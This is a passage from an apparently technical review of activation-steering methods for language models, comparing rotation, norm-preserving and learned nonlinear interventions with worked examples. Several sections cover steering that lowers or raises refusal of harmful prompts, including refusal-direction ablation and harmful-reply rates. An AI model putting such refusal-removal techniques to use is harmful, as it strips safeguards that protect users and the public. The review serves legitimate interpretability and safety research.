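| After rotation | 5 | 8.66 | 60° | 10 |
| After adding 4.74s | 5.74 | 9.95 | 60° | 11.49 |

Shrinking the last vector to length 10 gives exactly the rotated one. When α is fitted to each activation, the results of addition and rotation differ only in length. In practice, addition usually uses the same α for all activations, so the results also differ in angle. For example, adding the same 4.74s to an activation with alignment 0.1 and norm 40 turns it only to 78° from s.

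Addition lengthens an activation when the new alignment is further from zero than the old one, and shortens it when the new alignment is closer to zero. Ablation is the case γ = 0, and it reduces the norm of an activation with norm 10 and alignment 0.5 to 8.66. Experiments that lower refusal often move the alignment closer to zero, so in these experiments the choice may be between keeping the norm and letting it shrink. When γ = −c, addition leaves the norm unchanged and reflects the activation across the hyperplane perpendicular to s.

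### Householder pseudo-rotation

That mirror image, called a Householder reflection, is the basis of an earlier method from *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024). They observed that activations in the same layer tend to have similar norms. They argue that adding a large steering vector breaks this pattern and can reduce the output to gibberish, while adding a small one may not change behaviour enough.

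Their method trains a linear probe at each layer to separate desirable activations, such as those for true answers, from undesirable ones. The probe has no constant term, so its hyperplane passes through the origin. If w is the probe direction scaled to length one, reflecting an activation h across the hyperplane gives h − 2w(w·h). Ablation would subtract only half as much. A small neural network predicts an angle, and the method rotates h by that angle in the plane containing h and its reflection. This plane also contains w, so the result is a spherical update with a learned angle for each activation. The method leaves activations unchanged if the probe classifies them as desirable.

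Pham and Nguyen tested three chat models on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, editing the five layers whose probes were most accurate. Accuracy rose from 30% to 52% in Llama 2 7B and from 36% to 52% in Llama 3 8B. In Mistral 7B it rose by less than one point, within the margin of error. Adding a fixed vector at selected attention heads gave 34% in Llama 2 and 40% in Llama 3.

Without the angle network, accuracy returned to about the level of the unsteered models. This version apparently only reflects activations. A reflection preserves the norm exactly, just as a rotation does, so norm preservation alone cannot explain the gain, and the angle network mattered more. A network that predicted a whole vector to add also did worse than the full method, with 34% and 29% in the Llama models, though it had to predict thousands of numbers, while the angle network predicts one.

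The method also raised scores on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. The largest gain was on simple ethical questions, where Llama 2 7B went from 22% to 61%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 1/23, so it probably had only 23 questions. The tests were multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would refuse a request.

The claim that norms are similar within a layer holds for some model families. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at the last prompt token three-quarters of the way through each network. This figure was 6–9% in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma 2 9B, which they attribute to Gemma's extra normalisation layers. Across all prompt tokens it was about 100% or more in every model, partly because the first token in Llama and Qwen models can have a far larger norm than the rest. Because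 norms differ so much between tokens, preserving the norm means keeping each token's own norm.

### Spherical Steering and its gate

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, removed the trained parts. Their direction s is the difference in means between activations for true and false answers, scaled to length one. They steer with spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, a formula from computer animation. If θ is the angle between the activation and s, and u is the activation scaled to length one, the new direction is

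u′ = [sin((1−t)θ)/sin θ] u + [sin(tθ)/sin θ] s

and multiplying by r restores the norm. The number t is the fraction of the angle to cover. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points along s and keeps nothing of its remainder. In the example above, going from 84° to 60° takes t = 0.29.

A gate chooses t separately for each token. It compares two scores, e^(κc) for the truthful direction and e^(−κc) for the opposite one, where κ sets how sharply the gate responds. These expressions come from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a bell curve on a sphere. The gate computes

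δ = (e^(−κc) − e^(κc)) / (e^(−κc) + e^(κc))

which runs from −1 for activations aligned with s to 1 for activations pointing the opposite way. If δ is at or below a threshold b, the activation does not move. Above it, t = a(δ − b)/(1 − b), where a is the largest fraction allowed.

With κ = 10, b = 0.3 and a = 0.8, an activation with alignment 0.1 has a δ of −0.76 and is not rotated. At an alignment of −0.02, δ is 0.20, still below the threshold. At −0.1, δ is 0.76 and t is 0.53, so the activation rotates from 96° to 45°. Because t starts from zero at the threshold, two similar activations on either side of it end up close together. The gate in Adaptive Angular Steering lacks this property because it switches on at full strength.

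δ depends only on c, so it is a rescaled cosine with a single direction, although the paper describes the gate as responding to the model's uncertainty. The gate also treats c = 0 as neutral, but the two classes need not lie on opposite sides of zero when the direction is a difference in means. The layer rule in Selective Steering has the same problem.

On TruthfulQA, the method raised average multiple-choice accuracy from 38% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 52% in Qwen2.5 7B. Fixed addition reached 41% and 43%. For free-form answers, the main score was the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. The method raised this score from 48 to 55 in Llama and from 74 to 78 in Qwen, whereas fixed addition raised it to 50 in Llama and lowered it to 68 in Qwen.

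Some of the gap may come from the gate, which addition did not have. You et al. found that rotation still beat addition without the gate, but the quality of Qwen's free-form answers dropped sharply at high strengths. With the gate, quality remained stable. They also compared ungated rotation and addition at strengths that reduced the activations' effective rank (a measure of how many directions they use) by the same amount, and rotation was 8–10 points more accurate. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because one setting for all tokens produces different angles under the two methods.

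Large rotations damaged the model's answers even though the norm stayed fixed. In a TruthfulQA test at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 38% without steering to 97% at the highest strength, while the share of informative answers fell from 96% to 12%. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so many of the answers at that strength were probably close to refusals.

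### Separating the angle from the length

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their study to separate these factors. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each, they computed a difference in means from 256 contrasting pairs and steered at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the network.

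They first trained linear probes on three versions of each activation: the raw vector, the vector scaled to length one, and the norm alone. Removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This held even for Gemma, whose norms vary widely. The norm therefore contains almost no linearly readable information about these concepts, although the model may still use it for something else.

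They then compared six steering rules. In the table, "fixed" means that every token gets the same setting, chosen so that the average alignment reaches the target.

| Rule | What it does | Keeps the norm | Same final alignment for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Adds αs with one α | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | Adds αs, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds αs with α fitted to each token | No | Yes |
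| Spherical update | Turns each token to alignment γ | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed turn | Turns every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical update | Turns to alignment γ, then multiplies the norm by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Fixed addition and rescaled addition behaved almost identically, so restoring the norm after a fixed addition brought little benefit. Rescaled addition and the fixed turn both keep the norm, but the fixed turn raised perplexity far more at high strengths, so how the rotation is distributed across tokens must also matter. Matched addition and the spherical update give each activation the same direction and differ only in its length. They performed similarly at low strengths, but at high strengths the spherical update produced much higher perplexity and lower scores on the MMLU knowledge test.

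Tokens with very large norms may explain why the norm mattered in the last comparison but not in the first. A fixed addition hardly turns such a token, so there is little length to restore afterwards. A rule with a target alignment turns it as far as any other token, and restoring its norm then removes a large part of its remainder. The study does not test this explanation.

The scaled spherical update isolates the effect of the norm most directly, because β changes only the norm. The table shows perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

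| Target alignment γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Folds in which β = 1.2 was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 10 of 70 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 40 of 70 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 62 of 70 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 70 of 70 |

A fold is one run on one division of the data. Seven models, four datasets and two folds would make 56, so the 70 seem to include runs beyond the main design. At γ = 0.7, a norm 20% above the original gave the lowest perplexity every time, and perplexity was 1.8 times lower on average than with the norm unchanged. The effect on the target behaviour differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between the best and worst β.

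But even the best setting at γ = 0.7 left perplexity at more than 80 times its normal level, so the text was presumably useless. Steering at this strength also increased the target behaviour less, by 2 to 5 points compared with 6 to 7 at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, lengthening the activation by 20% lowered perplexity only from 1.71 to 1.69 times normal. The norm therefore affects stability under extreme steering, but these results give little reason to prefer a longer norm at moderate strengths.

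The best length is also unknown, because 1.2 was the largest value tested. Matched addition can lengthen an activation by more than this. Raising the alignment from 0.1 to 0.7 by addition multiplies the norm by 1.39.

### Choosing the least disruptive point

The spherical update is the shortest turn that reaches a given alignment, but it may not be the one that disturbs the model least. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* treats this choice as an optimisation problem. Its method, COAST, works with activations scaled to length one. All the points with alignment γ form a smaller sphere within the full one, much as all places at one latitude form a circle on a globe. COAST searches that latitude for the point x with the lowest cost

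J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

J measures how much steering changes other features that the model may represent. Steering an activation from h to x changes its component along a feature's direction f by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over features gives J, with Σ as the average of ffᵀ. Since nobody can list all the features, the researchers estimate Σ as the average of hhᵀ over activations from a sample of text. With this estimate, J penalizes a change more if it lies along a direction in which activations are usually large.

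Suppose an activation is (0, 0.8, 0.6), s is the first axis, and the target alignment is 0.6. Squared changes along the second axis are weighted nine times as heavily as those along the third. The first axis is left out because its change is the same at every permitted point. The spherical update gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), with a penalty of 9 × 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.24. COAST would give about (0.6, 0.73, 0.33), which changes the second axis less and the third more, reducing the penalty to 0.12.

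In general the minimum has no simple formula, so COAST starts at the spherical update and moves along the latitude by gradient descent. If the objective penalizes all directions equally, COAST stays at its starting point, so slerp is a special case of COAST.

Unlike the other methods here, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* includes a direct test on refusal. The researchers steered four models on harmful instructions and used HarmBench to measure how often the replies were harmful. Averaged over angles from 0° to 180°, the rates for COAST and Slerp were 52.1% and 51.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8% and 52.7% in Llama 3.2 3B, 6.9% and 7.6% in Qwen2.5 14B, and 19.5% and 19.3% in Gemma 2 9B. Perplexity was nearly the same for both methods, and average accuracy on six benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points. (These averages cover weak as well as strong steering, so they are not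 comparable with the best-angle scores for Angular Steering.)

COAST's method of choosing the point therefore hardly changed refusal or general ability. An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva suggests why. They kept the norm and alignment fixed but tilted the remainder away from v, which moves the activation along the latitude. Small tilts raised perplexity by about 5% and larger ones by about 22%, with similar results in both directions. The untilted spherical update was best in almost every case. If it is already near the best point on the latitude, COAST has little left to gain. However, they tried only eight directions of tilt, and COAST could be using others.

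Both COAST and Slerp did better than plain addition, which lost up to 20 points more accuracy at the same rate of harmful replies. Since Slerp did almost as well as COAST, the advantage must come mostly from features they share. Both preserve the norm, and both steer each activation toward a set alignment, whereas plain addition uses the same strength for every activation. The researchers did not test addition with its strength adjusted to reach the same alignment, so it is unclear which feature is responsible.

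They offer evidence that J measures real damage. In Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between J and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But stronger steering both raises J and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of distance would correlate with accuracy. A better test would compare how well J and the plain distance ‖x − h‖ predict accuracy.

### A path that depends on the activation

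At a given layer, all the methods so far steer every prompt towards the same direction. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, let the direction vary with the activation. They start with two sets of example activations on the sphere, one from desired and one from undesired behaviour, and look for a way to move the undesired set onto the desired one.

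The mathematical tool is a Schrödinger bridge. It describes particles that start out distributed like the undesired examples, move at random over the sphere, and end up distributed like the desired examples. Of all the random motions that do this, the bridge is the one closest to undirected drift. With a finite set of examples, the problem is to assign a weight to every pair of an undesired and a desired activation. Each pair's starting weight decreases as the squared distance between them along the sphere increases. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the weights until every undesired example has the same total weight, and every desired example does too. For example, with two undesired examples as rows and two desired examples as columns, starting weights of 0.4 and 0.1 in the first row and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second become 0.355 and 0.145 in the first row and 0.145 and 0.355 in the second.

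During generation, the method computes an average pull towards desired examples and an average push away from undesired ones. Examples near the current activation have more influence, which the fitted weights also adjust. The method then moves the activation along the sphere in short steps, recomputing the direction before each one, and restores the original norm at the end.

Two factors set the length of the steps. The first shortens them when the activation already aligns with the desired behaviour, using the same kind of score as the gate in Spherical Steering. The second shortens them when the prompt is unlike the examples. It ranks the prompt's distance from the examples against the distances in a reference set. Steering stays at full strength up to a chosen percentile, then falls linearly to zero at the 100th. If the cut-off is the 90th percentile, a prompt at the 95th gets half the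 usual strength.

This procedure reduces to a fixed direction if the data are linear in a suitable sense. For example, if the data form two Gaussian clouds in flat space with the same covariance Σ, and the kernel width b is the same for both, then the direction is the same everywhere in the limit where distance no longer affects the pairing weights. It is proportional to (Σ + bI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker studied this family of directions, with λ in place of b. If researchers applied the method to refusal, they could therefore use the variation in the computed direction from prompt to prompt as a measure of nonlinearity.

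Dalili and colleagues tested helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification, but not refusal. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 43 to 68 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 65 to 70 in Qwen2.5 7B, the best results among the eight steering methods compared. Replacing distance along the sphere with straight-line distance lowered performance in Llama. This supports using spherical distance for truthfulness, but it does not show that the activations lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, because they normalised the activations first.

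They also added a simpler gate, based on distance to the nearest undesired examples, to four steering methods in Llama 3.1 8B, including ordinary addition. With this gate, all four scored close to the unsteered model on mathematics and general knowledge, but lost 2 to 5 points on TruthfulQA. For prompts unlike the steering data, deciding whether to steer apparently protects general ability more than preserving the norm does.

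### Fixed norm or longer norm

Part of the argument for a fixed norm is that addition is hard to tune when activations differ in length. Scaling the added vector with the activation's norm avoids this problem without turning addition into a rotation. Sadeghi and Becker add a‖h‖s, so the resulting angle depends only on a and the starting alignment. Steering towards "unknown" with this rule made models decline factual questions more often. The rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where their wrong answers had varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had kept giving the same wrong answer.

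Direct comparisons between the two approaches give mixed results. Spherical Steering beat fixed addition on truthfulness in its own paper, but fixed addition scored higher in three of four models in the tests by Dalili and colleagues. On detoxification, fixed addition raised perplexity from 15 to 76 in Falcon 7B, while Spherical Steering raised it from 22 to 68 in Qwen2.5 7B. One would expect neither pattern if preserving the norm were the key to stable text.

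The argument for a larger norm has better-controlled evidence, but its explanation is less convincing. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can carry more information alongside the steered concept. However, the normalised copy that enters the next attention or MLP step is the same for every β, so the norm can only matter in the residual stream. There, a longer activation changes direction less when a layer adds its output. Strong steering gives later layers unfamiliar input, so perhaps a longer activation helps by limiting how much their output can change its direction.

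This account would also limit where a larger norm is useful. Aparin and Gaintseva steered a single layer late in the network, but many refusal experiments steer at every layer. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 at ten successive layers would make it about six times as large, ignoring what the layers themselves add. The account doesn't apply to methods that edit the normalised copy, as Vu and Nguyen do.

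There is little evidence on how the norm matters for refusal itself. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of steering by category of harm, found rotation more effective on harmful prompts than a matched additive update. The finding that direction carries the information probably extends to refusal, because ablating one direction has such a large effect on it, but nobody seems to have trained the three probes on refused and answered prompts. The finding on perplexity depends less on the concept, because steering reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But that experiment used only positive target alignments, up to 0.7. Lowering refusal usually means reducing an alignment that is already positive, and addition then shortens the activation until it is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

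For moderate rotations, keeping the norm fixed is a reasonable default because it removes one setting and appears to have almost no downside. The available results don't show that steering works because the norm is fixed. A direct test for refusal would compare rotation with matched addition, using each to bring every activation to the same alignment. It would run the comparison in both directions, at one layer and at all layers, and measure both refusal and perplexity.

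## Learned rotations and learned nonlinear interventions

The rotations described so far start from a direction or plane that researchers estimate beforehand, usually from differences in means. Two other methods learn the intervention itself. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) learn a rotation in a subspace of any chosen dimension. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) learns a nonlinear map and compares it with a linear map trained on the same objective. Kim's comparison is the most direct causal test so far of whether nonlinearity matters for controlling refusal.

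### A rotation in many dimensions

The method of Bunin and colleagues, StiefelSteer, multiplies an activation h by the matrix

M = I + B(Q − I)Bᵀ

B has n perpendicular columns of unit length, and Q is an n-by-n rotation matrix. Mathematicians call the set of all such B a Stiefel manifold, hence the name. Bᵀh gives the activation's n coordinates in the subspace spanned by the columns. Multiplying them by Q − I gives the change caused by the rotation, and B maps that change back into the activation. If h is perpendicular to the subspace, Bᵀh is zero and the activation stays the same.

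Suppose an activation is (1, 2, 2, 5), the subspace consists of the first three coordinates, and Q shifts those coordinates one place along, moving the third to the first place. The result is (2, 1, 2, 5). The fourth coordinate and the norm, √34, are unchanged. The transpose of M contains Qᵀ in place of Q, so it shifts the three coordinates back and restores the original activation. The same holds for every B and Q, because a rotation preserves the length of the part inside the subspace and M doesn't change the part outside.

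When n = 2, Q is a two-by-two rotation matrix and M rotates an activation by a fixed offset in a steering plane. Bunin and colleagues state that every rotation-based steering operator they know of has this form. This holds exactly for Selective Steering, which applies one matrix to every activation at a layer. But no single M reproduces rotation to a target angle, which chooses the amount of turning separately for each activation, or the spherical update, which also chooses the plane for each activation.

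A rotation in n dimensions can always be split into rotations in perpendicular planes, each by its own fixed angle, plus one axis that stays still if n is odd. With n = 35, StiefelSteer therefore applies at most 17 plane rotations at once. This is still a linear map on a flat subspace, so its success could support the claim that refusal uses several dimensions, but not that refusal is curved.

### Learning the subspace and the rotation

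To strengthen refusal, Bunin and colleagues train B and Q to make refusals of harmful prompts more probable, with the model's weights frozen. A second term in the objective penalises changes in the model's output on unrelated instructions. Q starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from the unmodified model whatever B is.

M would lose its properties after an ordinary gradient step, because the columns of B would no longer have length one and Q would no longer be a rotation. The same problem arises for a point that must stay on a circle of radius one. From (1, 0), a step of 0.5 along the tangent leads to (1, 0.5), which lies outside the circle, and dividing by its length of 1.12 brings it back to (0.89, 0.45). Bunin and colleagues make the equivalent correction to the matrices after each step. Their two variants, labelled Cayley and Stiefel in their results, differ in how they bring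 Q back to the set of rotations.

For a model with 3,584-dimensional activations and n = 35, B and Q together contain about 127,000 numbers per layer. This is far fewer than the 12.8 million in an unrestricted matrix, but 35 times as many as in one steering vector.

### Strengthening refusal and its cost

The main test used 200 harmful prompts and two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. The learned additive direction is the vector that Wollschläger and colleagues optimise for its effect on refusal. Perplexity is measured on ordinary text, and the last column gives accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

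| Method | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Unsafe (Qwen3Guard) | Perplexity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.52 | 0.71 | 26.4 | 0.60 |
| Angular Steering | 0.47 | 0.72 | 27.7 | 0.50 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.20 | 0.35 | 4603 | 0.00 |
| Learned additive direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 35.8 | 0.04 |
| StiefelSteer, Cayley | 0.01 | 0.01 | 24.5 | 0.58 |
| StiefelSteer, Stiefel | 0.00 | 0.00 | 26.1 | 0.65 |

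The learned rotation and the learned additive direction are nearly tied on safety, with a difference of 0.02, or four prompts out of 200. But the additive direction reduced accuracy in mathematics from 0.60 to 0.04, while the learned rotation left it about the same. Scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed under either method, so the additive direction mainly affected answers that need several steps of reasoning. The mathematics score could have fallen either because the model can no longer do the arithmetic or because it has started to refuse mathematics problems.

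Spherical Steering seems to have broken the model. The model's output had a perplexity of 4603 and no longer consisted of sentences, so its lower unsafe rate is not evidence that it refused more. On another model, the output under Spherical Steering was mostly blank space, yet the classifiers gave it an unsafe rate of 0.43 or more.

Falcon3 7B is a base model without safety training, so the intervention had to produce refusals largely from scratch. The two variants of StiefelSteer lowered its unsafe rate, as judged by Llama Guard, from 0.73 to 0.20 and 0.29, while the other methods left it at 0.67 or higher. However, much of the unsteered model's output that the classifiers had marked unsafe was irrelevant text, such as a source file. The third model, a hardened version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, already refused all 200 prompts, so its refusal rate could not be raised.

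The comparison favours the learned rotation because it trains far more parameters than the additive method. A low-rank adapter, a common form of light fine-tuning that also trains a small set of extra weights, would have been a closer match in capacity, but Bunin and colleagues did not include one. Angular Steering may also have been at a disadvantage. In the refusal-lowering tests on DeepSeek-R1-7B, all methods acted at the same two layers. If that was also true here, Angular Steering acted at far fewer layers than Vu and Nguyen use.

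We don't know how often the steered models refuse harmless requests, because Bunin and colleagues checked the replies to 50 harmless prompts only for unsafe content. They point out that a model refusing every input would pass that check. The mathematics scores are indirect evidence against blanket refusal, but school problems are very different from the borderline requests that models tend to refuse wrongly. The harmful test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts, and nobody tried to circumvent the defence, so Bunin and colleagues do not present the results as evidence of robustness.

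In the other direction, StiefelSteer lowered refusal at least as much as every method it was compared with on all three models.

### Whether the defence is an inverse

The paper describes the refusal-strengthening operator inconsistently. In describing the method and the main experiment, it says that one learned operator serves both purposes, with M lowering refusal and its transpose raising it. But in describing training, it says that the defence needs its own targets, namely refusals, and when listing its limitations, it again refers to the defensive operator as trained. For the hardened Qwen model, it also reports different numbers of layers for the two operators, which would be impossible if one were the transpose of the other.

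This matters because the algebra does not guarantee that the inverse strengthens refusal. Mᵀ restores an activation that M has already turned, but it moves an unsteered activation to a new position. Suppose the refusal direction is at 0° in a plane and a harmful prompt's activation has length one and lies at 30°, so its component along the refusal direction is 0.87. If M turns it by 120°, it moves to 150° and the component becomes −0.87. The inverse turns the original activation to −90°, where the component is zero, so both operations lower it. Bunin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the transpose induces refusal and call it an empirical observation. If they trained the defence separately, the reported scores are not evidence for that observation either.

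### The dimension sweep

Bunin and colleagues also varied n on DeepSeek-R1-7B, rotating every layer. They scored replies with Llama Guard on a scale from 1 (safe) to 4, on which the unsteered model averaged 2.62. Training had no useful effect in either direction at n = 2, where the two variants trained to produce refusals averaged 2.62 and 2.73. The Cayley variant reached 1.00 at n = 20, and the Stiefel variant reached 1.01 at n = 35. Scores then stayed near 1 up to n = 300, apart from a few rises to at most 1.32. The effect levels off at less than 1% of the 3,584 available dimensions.

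The failure at n = 2 needs explaining, because other rotation methods work in two dimensions. Vu and Nguyen lowered refusal in six models by turning activations to a target angle in a plane. Dang and Ngo lowered it by turning them by a fixed angle, which is the n = 2 case. Those were other models, but Angular Steering also lowered refusal in DeepSeek-R1-7B, though it hardly increased refusal when used for that purpose, so two dimensions are not always too few.

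A target angle has an advantage over a fixed turn because it adapts to where each activation starts. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations of length one at 60° and −60° from the refusal direction, so each has a component of 0.5 along it. A target of 0° raises both components to 1. A fixed turn of φ changes them to cos(60° + φ) and cos(−60° + φ), and their sum, cos φ, is largest when φ is zero. So if activations are spread evenly around the refusal direction, no fixed turn can raise their average component along it. In more dimensions, a learned rotation can use other planes, including some in which most harmful prompts lie on the same side of the refusal direction.

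Training may also fail to find a good plane. When Q is the identity, M is the identity for any B, so at the start changing B has no effect and only Q receives a useful gradient. If B begins as a random plane, it contains only about 2% of an activation's length, so rotating within it changes the activation very little and provides a weak training signal. A random 35-dimensional subspace contains about 10% of the length, and Q then has 595 independent angles instead of one. Vu and Nguyen avoid the problem by building their plane from differences in means. Starting the two-dimensional version from their plane would show whether the obstacle is having only two dimensions or finding the right plane.

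The sweep also applied the rotation at every layer, and Dang and Ngo found that a fixed offset worked much better at selected layers than at all of them.

The number of dimensions a learned rotation needs is not the number that refusal occupies. On the same model and scale, the learned additive direction, which uses one dimension per layer, scored between 1.02 and 1.11 regardless of how many layers it acted on. Addition can move an activation any distance along a direction, but rotation can only redistribute the length the activation already has inside the subspace, so it may need a larger subspace to have enough length to redistribute.

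Wang and colleagues likewise found that one dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training. They built subspaces in three ways from the differences between paired harmful and harmless activations. All three worked in Qwen2.5 3B, but the PCA version failed in Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because PCA subtracts the average of these differences, which is the difference in means itself. The safety subspaces hardly affected a model instructed to refuse everything, so the one-dimensional result applies to safety refusals and not to refusal in general.

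Bunin and colleagues traced how their interventions moved an activation during training. The additive method moved it within the plane of the first two principal components. Both rotations moved it mostly along the third component, in opposite directions, and ended far from the refusal direction. In the introduction, they take the near-orthogonality of the steered activations as a sign that safety-relevant structure extends well beyond the refusal direction. They later withdraw that reading because unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default. They conclude that controlling refusal does not require an estimate of the refusal direction, but they do not claim that one direction is insufficient. They say that testing this would require constraining the rotation towards the refusal direction and measuring what is lost.

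### A nonlinear map compared with linear ones

Kim starts from a different way of writing linear steering. One can change to a new set of coordinates, adjust one of them, and change back. In linear steering the change of coordinates is a matrix. Kim replaces it with an invertible neural network f, so that the steered activation is

h′ = f⁻¹(f(h) + αe₁)

where e₁ is the first coordinate axis and α is the size of the adjustment. If f is linear, h′ − h always points the same way. If f is nonlinear, the direction can differ from one activation to the next.

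For example, suppose again that harmless activations fill a disc around the origin and harmful ones fill a ring outside it. Moving harmful points into the disc by addition would take a different vector for each side of the ring. In polar coordinates, the same change works for every harmful point, which is to set the radius to a value typical of the disc and keep the angle. With a radius of 0.7, the point (2.5, 0) moves to (0.7, 0), and (0, −2.5) moves to (0, −0.7).

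Kim trained f on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts by copying the first coordinate from one activation to the other. The training objective rewards f if this makes activations at later tokens and layers resemble those of the other class along the difference in means at each site. The test measured refusal on 313 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1, with low scores for both refusals and useless answers.

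| Intervention | Where it acts | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nonlinear map | One token at one layer | 0.813 | 0.760 |
| Linear shift along differences in means | All the later sites used in training | 0.689 | 0.415 |
| Same map retrained as linear | One token at one layer | 0.010 | 0.072 |

The linear shift directly set the component along the difference in means to the other class's average at every site in the training objective. Its lower scores imply that the nonlinear map does more than move those components to that average. But the comparison does not isolate nonlinearity, because the shift acts at many later sites and the map acts at one earlier site. A linear edit at the earlier site could also change more than those components at the later sites.

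The retrained map is the better control because it has the same objective and training procedure as the nonlinear map but is linear. Its scores are close to zero, and Kim concludes that nonlinearity clearly contributes to the effect. The size of the drop is striking because ordinary linear methods, applied at many tokens, scored about as high as the nonlinear map. Linear methods can therefore control refusal in these models, although one linear edit at one token, learned with this objective, failed.

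Kim did not report the intermediate case of adding a difference in means at the same single site with a well-chosen strength. If that also failed, it would suggest that no simple linear edit works at that site. If it worked, the retrained map must have failed because its training went wrong.

Nor is it clear that the two maps had equal capacity, because Kim gives the size of the nonlinear network but not of the linear one. Matching the number of weights would not be enough in any case. When f is linear, the whole intervention reduces to

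h′ = h + (c − w·h)u

where c is the value copied into the first coordinate, w is the direction that the map reads, and u is the direction that it writes. However large the matrix, only those two vectors affect the result. All the weights of a nonlinear network can matter, because they let the written direction vary with the prompt. A fairer linear opponent would adjust several coordinates at once at the same site. If a linear edit in 5 or 35 dimensions closed the gap, the advantage would come from having more dimensions and not from curvature.

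Kim also argues that the nonlinear map is more precise, because its total change to the activations was more than 100 times smaller than that of any linear method. In Llama, the total was 3.5, compared with 1,816 for adding the difference in means. But addition acted at 572 sites per prompt, so its average change per site was about 3.2. The nonlinear map changed the activations at least as much where it acted, and its total was smaller because it acted only once. The totals don't show whether linear methods need so many sites. Kim reports no test of general ability, so the edit's effect on harmless requests is also unknown.

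The objective relies on linear directions, since it rewards a map for shifting later activations along differences in means. Even if the nonlinear map found a curved feature at one layer, it was trained on the assumption that later layers represent the outcome at least partly along linear directions.

### How much a flexible map can prove

With a sufficiently flexible map, researchers can seem to find structure that a model does not use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which researchers swap part of an activation between two inputs and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They prove that if the map into new coordinates can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, so a successful match is uninformative.

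They also trained such maps on language models, using a task of completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm tracked the order of the names. A nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly in models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. It also worked in small trained models that had never learned the task. As a larger model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss nonlinear features, but without that restriction they have no principled limit on how complex the map may be.

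This objection is weaker against Kim's result than the theorem alone suggests. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training on limited data would find one that works on new inputs. Kim's map was small and worked on prompts from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Its effect was small at early layers, peaked at middle layers and declined at later ones, which Kim takes as a sign that the map cannot create a feature at an arbitrary layer. This is a fair argument, but the later decline may also occur because a late edit has less computation left to influence. A stronger check would be to train the same map in a model with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did. If the map also brought later activations into line there, its success in a trained model would be weak evidence of how that model encodes refusal.

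Fixing the form of the map in advance makes it less flexible. *Curveball Steering* does this with polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of the coordinates as extra dimensions and then applies PCA. A straight line in the enlarged space corresponds to a curve in the original activation space, and the method steers along that curve. The paper reports better control than linear steering for several behaviours, but the ones it describes do not include refusal.

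### Eleven directions with one effect

The study of 11 refusal categories by Joad and colleagues is a reason for caution about both learned methods, because it shows that many different linear interventions lead to the same behaviour. They computed each refusal direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not, then added it while three models answered the same 200 test prompts. These were chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones.

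In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusal to 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of benign ones. The other two models behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete questions. With that direction, refusal reached only 65% of harmful prompts in Llama 3 8B and stayed at the unsteered level of 50% in Qwen 7B.

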